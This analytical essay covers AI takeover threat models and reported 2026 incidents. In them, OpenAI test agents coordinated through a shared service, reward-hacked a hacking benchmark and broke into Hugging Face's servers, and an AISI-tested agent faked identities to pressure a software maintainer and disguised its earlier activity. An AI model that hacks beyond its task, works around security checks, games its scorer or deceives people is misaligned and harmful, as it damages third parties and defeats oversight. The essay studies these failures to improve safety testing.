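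The psychologist Thomas Griffiths attributes this difference to human limits. People divide problems into smaller goals because they have little time and computing power, and can pass information to one another only slowly. A system with enough computation could plan all the way to the final goal. Any Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the fastest human solvers use about 50 because they work through stages they can remember, such as completing one side first. Similarly, Go programs can seem to play aimlessly because they choose moves that slightly improve the chance of winning many moves later, even if those moves complete no step a human would recognise.

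1a3orn, another LessWrong user, replied to the commenter that this assumes AI agents can plan with especially little effort. Language-model agents have been particularly bad at planning over medium distances and at recovering when a plan goes wrong. The first AIs capable of endangering humanity might therefore be worse at planning than people, need more effort to do it, and do less of it.

Experiments with language-model agents partly support 1a3orn. Paglieri and colleagues' agents did worse when they planned at every step, because each new plan partly undid the last one. A chess program can change its aim on every move without a penalty, because the board contains everything it needs to start again. Most projects are more like the agents' task than like chess, because a half-finished project is often worth nothing to whoever abandons it.

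Agents have improved a great deal since then, and GPT-6 Astra could work out the rules of unfamiliar games and plan with them. That weakens the claim that agents are bad at planning in general, but the games had fixed rules and no opponents trying to stop the model. The two sides also disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. The commenter and 1a3orn were discussing the weakest AIs that could be dangerous, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind one far more capable than people.

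### Catastrophe without a plan

In all these scenarios, an AI tries to take over at some point. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes how people might lose control more gradually. Harms recommends it for risks that the five-stage estimate leaves out.

In the first half of the essay, companies and governments use AI to improve whatever they can measure. A police force, for example, can count reported crimes more easily than actual ones, so an AI rewarded for lowering that count may discourage people from reporting crimes. At first, people notice such problems and correct them. As AIs do more of the work, people understand less of it and increasingly rely on other AIs and other imperfect measures to judge whether a correction worked. Eventually people can no longer steer their society, even though no AI planned to take control.

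The second half is about AIs that do seek influence. Training rewards an AI for appearing useful, and an AI that wants influence has reason to appear useful, so training may produce such AIs unintentionally. They behave well while that serves them. Then a war or natural disaster disrupts the systems people depend on, many AIs stop cooperating at about the same time, and people can't regain control. The AIs needn't have agreed on this beforehand, since each may be responding to the same crisis.

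Carlsmith accepts that AIs might begin with smaller aims, but he expects takeover scenarios to involve AIs aiming directly at takeover at some point. If he is right, the second half of Christiano's essay describes how an attempt could begin without a plan, with some planning coming later. The essay's first half doesn't depend on any AI aiming at takeover.

An obvious objection to the first half is that people have always had to deal with bad measures. Schools teach to the test and managers manipulate sales figures, yet societies notice many of these problems and change the rules. Christiano's argument works only if AI makes the problems grow faster than people can notice them. That is plausible where results take years to appear, but much less so where people can see a failure directly, such as a bridge collapse. A gradual loss of control would also leave more time to respond than a sudden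 attack, though it might never produce an event alarming enough to make people act.

Some people don't regard a peaceful transfer of power as a catastrophe. One reader of Carlsmith's framework argues that AIs would usually gain more from trade and compromise than from a risky war, and could lawfully acquire most of the world's wealth. If those AIs had experiences and interests of their own, he sees no strong reason to object. Another reader answered that they might later decide people were using too many resources, then legally reduce human rights and numbers until only a small population remained in something like a nature reserve. The law would do little to protect people from this if they no longer had any influence over it.

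The first reader also doubts that AIs would unite against humanity, and expects future conflicts to have people and AIs on both sides. A third reader replied with the example of the Neanderthals. Early modern humans had no common leader, often fought one another, and had reasons to avoid violence with their neighbours, but this reader thinks they still largely caused the Neanderthals' extinction. Researchers disagree about how much competition, climate and the small size of Neanderthal groups each contributed. If competition was the main cause, modern humans displaced the Neanderthals without a shared plan.

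## What do the incidents and safety evaluations of 2026 show?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill and hadn't asked them to attack anybody. Because the agents' written reasoning survives, investigators could look for signs that they had planned the attack before the test or turned to it after meeting obstacles.

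The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed the records of about 1,300 agents. OpenAI published its own technical report in August, on the same day as this account.

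### How the attack on Hugging Face developed

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data. ExploitGym estimates that roughly 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give access to the data. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but the agents shared a service for installing software and found they could leave messages in it. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message asking for ideas. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 95% of these agents were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

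Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task without using the flaw. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and thought an automated scorer would examine how they got the data, so they spent days looking for ways to fool a check that OpenAI wasn't running. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it was hard for the agents to discover their mistake.

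The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the main steps, with approximate times.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 08:00 | An agent notices a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might be useful, and considers asking the others for login details |
| 10 July, 09:40 | Another agent finds working login details exposed on the internet |
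| 11 July, 04:40 | The same agent finds a way to read private files |
| 11 July, 16:00 | A different agent runs its own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July, 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop running, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |

The agents took 56 hours to get from first showing interest in the dataset to running commands on the servers, but none of them had to plan that far ahead. Each discovery led to the next step, and whichever agent was well placed to take it did so. When the way to read private files appeared on the message board, hundreds of agents dropped other work, and over 90% of the 533 agents already active there joined the attack.

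Wijk and colleagues used an AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, 44 as exploring opportunistically, and only 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. They add that agents "often lacked a clear story" for how the attack would help them.

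OpenAI describes the motive differently, as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Both accounts could be true of many agents, since a record of an earlier attempt might contain a solution and clues about the scoring. On either account, the agents were trying to pass the test, and along the way they found attacking Hugging Face as a means of doing so. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent was working out what it could do, not trying to break things.

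### Planning after the start

The agents planned a good deal during the test. On 9 July, an agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the message board. It assigned other agents to three approaches at once: swapping the target program for an easier one, altering the records, and interfering with the scoring. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with it.

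This coordinator also changed its plan. It was looking for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs used in the test, although it rated one as unlikely. The agents it sent to look found none, and it then seemed to put less effort into the attack.

Some agents tried experiments that could end their own runs so that the others could learn from the result, a risk that would have made little sense for an agent working alone. In one case, an agent announced a dangerous test and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it.

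The group could therefore continue after one agent reached a dead end. Suppose an experiment has a 20% chance of success and otherwise ends the run of the agent that tries it. If ten agents try in turn and their chances are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds, and the other agents can use the result.

The agents were much worse at prediction. Their computing environments sometimes restarted without warning, and they tried to predict when this would happen next. One agent forecast a restart on very little evidence and told others to prepare, but other agents quickly showed why the forecast was wrong. After two large waves of restarts, another agent predicted when the next wave would come and persuaded others to speed up their work, but no wave came at that time.

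The agents' efforts to avoid detection were also short-sighted. They worked around automated security checks that blocked their next move, but rarely reasoned about hiding from people. This hindered them less than one might expect. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using an improvised message board, but decided not to stop the run. OpenAI wiped the board on 6 July after an outage and restarted its cyber tests the next day. It didn't connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

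### What training had prepared

Neither investigation reports that a plan to attack Hugging Face existed before the July test. But the agents had learned some of the necessary habits in training. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried and failed to get onto the internet through the shared software service, but accidentally left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent deliberately left a note asking for a missing file, and others soon found such notes and added their own.

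OpenAI later reviewed the training of the research model. Cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on. The rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but more of them involved serious breaches, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to have. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour, which made it more likely to happen again. In the terms used here, training had prepared a policy by making the agents more likely to look for a way around an impossible task and to ask one another for help. It hadn't given them a plan for any particular target.

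OpenAI's figures suggest that obstacles prompted this behaviour. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI chose the tasks, so troublesome agents picking the hard ones can't explain this. But agents keep going longer on hard tasks, which gives them more time to find the board, and participation rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed. The figures don't separate the effect of being stuck from that of having more time.

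### What the investigators could not establish

OpenAI defined the period that the outside investigation covered and agreed the questions. The investigation's scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The account of training above therefore relies on OpenAI's word. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run new tests on the research model because OpenAI had shut off access to it.

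Many of the records were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the reading. These copies made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators warn that the copies may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was, and that they can't rule out deliberate deception. The message counts are fairly reliable, more so than the explanations of why agents did things.

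It's also unclear how the agents would have finished. Most of the important coordinators stopped at the same moment on 12 July, apparently because something outside the test ended their runs. By the end of the period studied, the agents hadn't found a general way past the scorer they imagined.

### One agent that kept going

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident later the same month that involved fewer agents but much more deception of people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

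In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are hard to compare because the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left behind public messages and usable accounts, which later agents found and used.

Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project, learned about the project's maintainers, and invented identities to pressure one of them. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

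This agent planned further ahead than most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it tried to deceive people, which those agents rarely did. But AISI concludes that it was acting to complete its assigned task, and that the deception emerged as it did so. In several runs, a mistake in AISI's instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed.

That mistake doesn't fully explain why agents broke the rules, because they also did so in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. They may have met other difficulties or found the forbidden route first. AISI also doesn't know how far the agent believed it was dealing with real people rather than part of a simulation. If it thought it was in a simulation, its behaviour is weaker evidence that it would knowingly harm anyone.

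Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected the incidents were a stunt to advertise powerful models. That is harder to believe of AISI's case, because a government institute ran the test and admitted its own mistakes.

### Are AI failures consistent or erratic?

In both incidents, agents pursued an aim for days. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) had instead predicted that the failures of advanced AI would look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal, particularly on long tasks.

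Their method is to give a model the same question at least 30 times and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance its error-incoherence. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

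For programming tasks, each software test is scored 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose the code passes a test in 80% of attempts. The average score is 0.2 below a perfect 1, so bias² is 0.04. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Adding the two gives a total error of 0.20. The incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, 0.16 / 0.20, or 0.8.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety, though not every model did every task. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because models reason longer about harder questions, but even on the same question, long attempts were more incoherent than short ones and about as accurate.

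The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend for the hardest questions was noisy.

I think the result for longer reasoning is sound but is weaker evidence about dangerous goals than the researchers suggest. A model that fails a test every time has an incoherence of 0, but it may fail because it lacks the ability to pass rather than because it is pursuing a wrong goal.

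The measure can also rise because a model has improved. In the programming example, the incoherence for a single test equals the pass rate, which was 0.8 in both cases. If a larger model succeeds in a third of its attempts at a problem that a smaller one never solved, incoherence on that problem rises from 0 to 0.33. Something similar may explain part of the result for large models on hard questions. It doesn't readily explain the result for longer reasoning, because models pass hard tests less often, which would lower the measure.

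A more serious problem for this question is that an adaptive agent may pursue one aim in different ways. Suppose an agent takes money in one run, computer access in another and somebody's password in a third, because those were the opportunities it had. Researchers would record high variance if they scored what it took, but the same result every time if they scored whether it had gained power it wasn't supposed to have.

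Groups of agents may also be more consistent than their members. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers from a model reduced incoherence. In the programming example, averaging four independent attempts reduces the variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and leaves bias² at 0.04, so incoherence falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Agents can't average actions they have already taken, but they can talk one another out of a bad idea, as they did with the forecasts of restarts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made many individual errors, but the group kept working towards the same goal for days.

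The researchers also conclude that erratic failures make it more important to study reward hacking, where a model finds an unintended way to score well. The Hugging Face attack does fit this conclusion, since OpenAI classifies it as reward hacking.

### Would poor planning make a model safe?

A developer might judge a model to be low-risk partly because it plans badly over long periods. For example, the developer might say that its agents couldn't carry out a serious attack lasting several days because they lose track of a plan after a day. This example is hypothetical, as I can't point to a published risk report or system card (the document a developer releases about a model's abilities and risks) that clearly makes this argument.

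The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence against that inference. The message board outlasted many of the agents that used it, so one agent could continue from another's results. A test of a single agent's planning would have missed this, and might also have missed how far an agent could get by exploring without a clear idea of what it would find.

The agents didn't hide from people for long, misjudged how OpenAI was scoring them, and spent days on an unnecessary problem. From this evidence of poor planning, a developer could reasonably have concluded that they would struggle to conceal a campaign for months, which an attempted takeover might require. But it would have been a mistake to think they couldn't do serious damage to another company within a week.

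OpenAI's reassurance is based on safeguards, not on limits to planning. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. If the 700 attackers had acted independently, a reduction of that size would have left about seven.

But the agents didn't act independently. Once one had found a way in and told the others, nearly all of them joined. Safeguards that make each agent less likely to start an attack might prevent attacks altogether, or might only delay them until one agent in a large group succeeds. OpenAI would need to test groups of agents that can communicate to find out which.

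### What a better test would vary

AISI measures hacking skill with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into step by step. One range simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. The number of steps completed measures how far an agent got, but not how well it planned or recovered from failures.

Suppose a careful agent completes each step with probability 0.98 but never recovers from a failure. A second agent succeeds on its first attempt at a step 86% of the time, but can retry each failed step once with the same chance of success. If the steps are independent, the two agents complete all 32 steps about equally often. The table shows that small changes to the test would make their completion rates differ.

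| Version of the test | Careful agent | Agent that retries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 52% | 53% |
| Any failed step ends the run | 52% | 1% |
| One step always fails at the first attempt | 0% | 47% |

The second row adds dead ends, and the third adds a surprise. A good test would include both surprises that an agent could have foreseen, such as a password that expires at a stated time, and surprises that it couldn't. An agent with a good contingent plan should handle the foreseeable ones with little extra thought, while an agent that relies on adaptation should handle both kinds about equally well.

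Testers could also vary when agents reason, giving some agents all their reasoning tokens before the first action and others the same number to spend between actions. If the two groups did equally well in a predictable network, but the group that reasoned only at the start did much worse after surprises, the difference would show how much the agents depended on reasoning between actions.

To help locate the weakness, evaluators could give some agents a correct plan, some a plan that stops working halfway through, and some no plan. If the correct plan raised scores a lot, poor planning was holding the agents back. If it made little difference, they were probably failing at execution. The plan that stops working would test whether agents notice the problem and replace the plan or keep following it.

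To find out whether obstacles cause harmful behaviour, testers would need to make a random half of the tasks impossible, inside a sealed copy of the network where a forbidden shortcut could do no harm. They would ask each agent at the start how it intended to proceed, then record whether and when it took the shortcut. If agents took it only after several failures, the obstacles probably caused it, but if they took it equally often in possible and impossible tasks, it would need another explanation. An agent might conceal its intentions, so testers should compare its answer with its reasoning and first actions.

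Detecting rare behaviour would still require many runs. If an agent does something dangerous once in a thousand runs, there is about an 11% chance of observing it in 122 runs and a 95% chance in about 3,000. Even 3,000 runs could miss the most important risk if each agent ran alone, because one agent's rare discovery can change what hundreds of others do. Some runs should therefore let agents communicate, and evaluators should count the group's result as well as each agent's.
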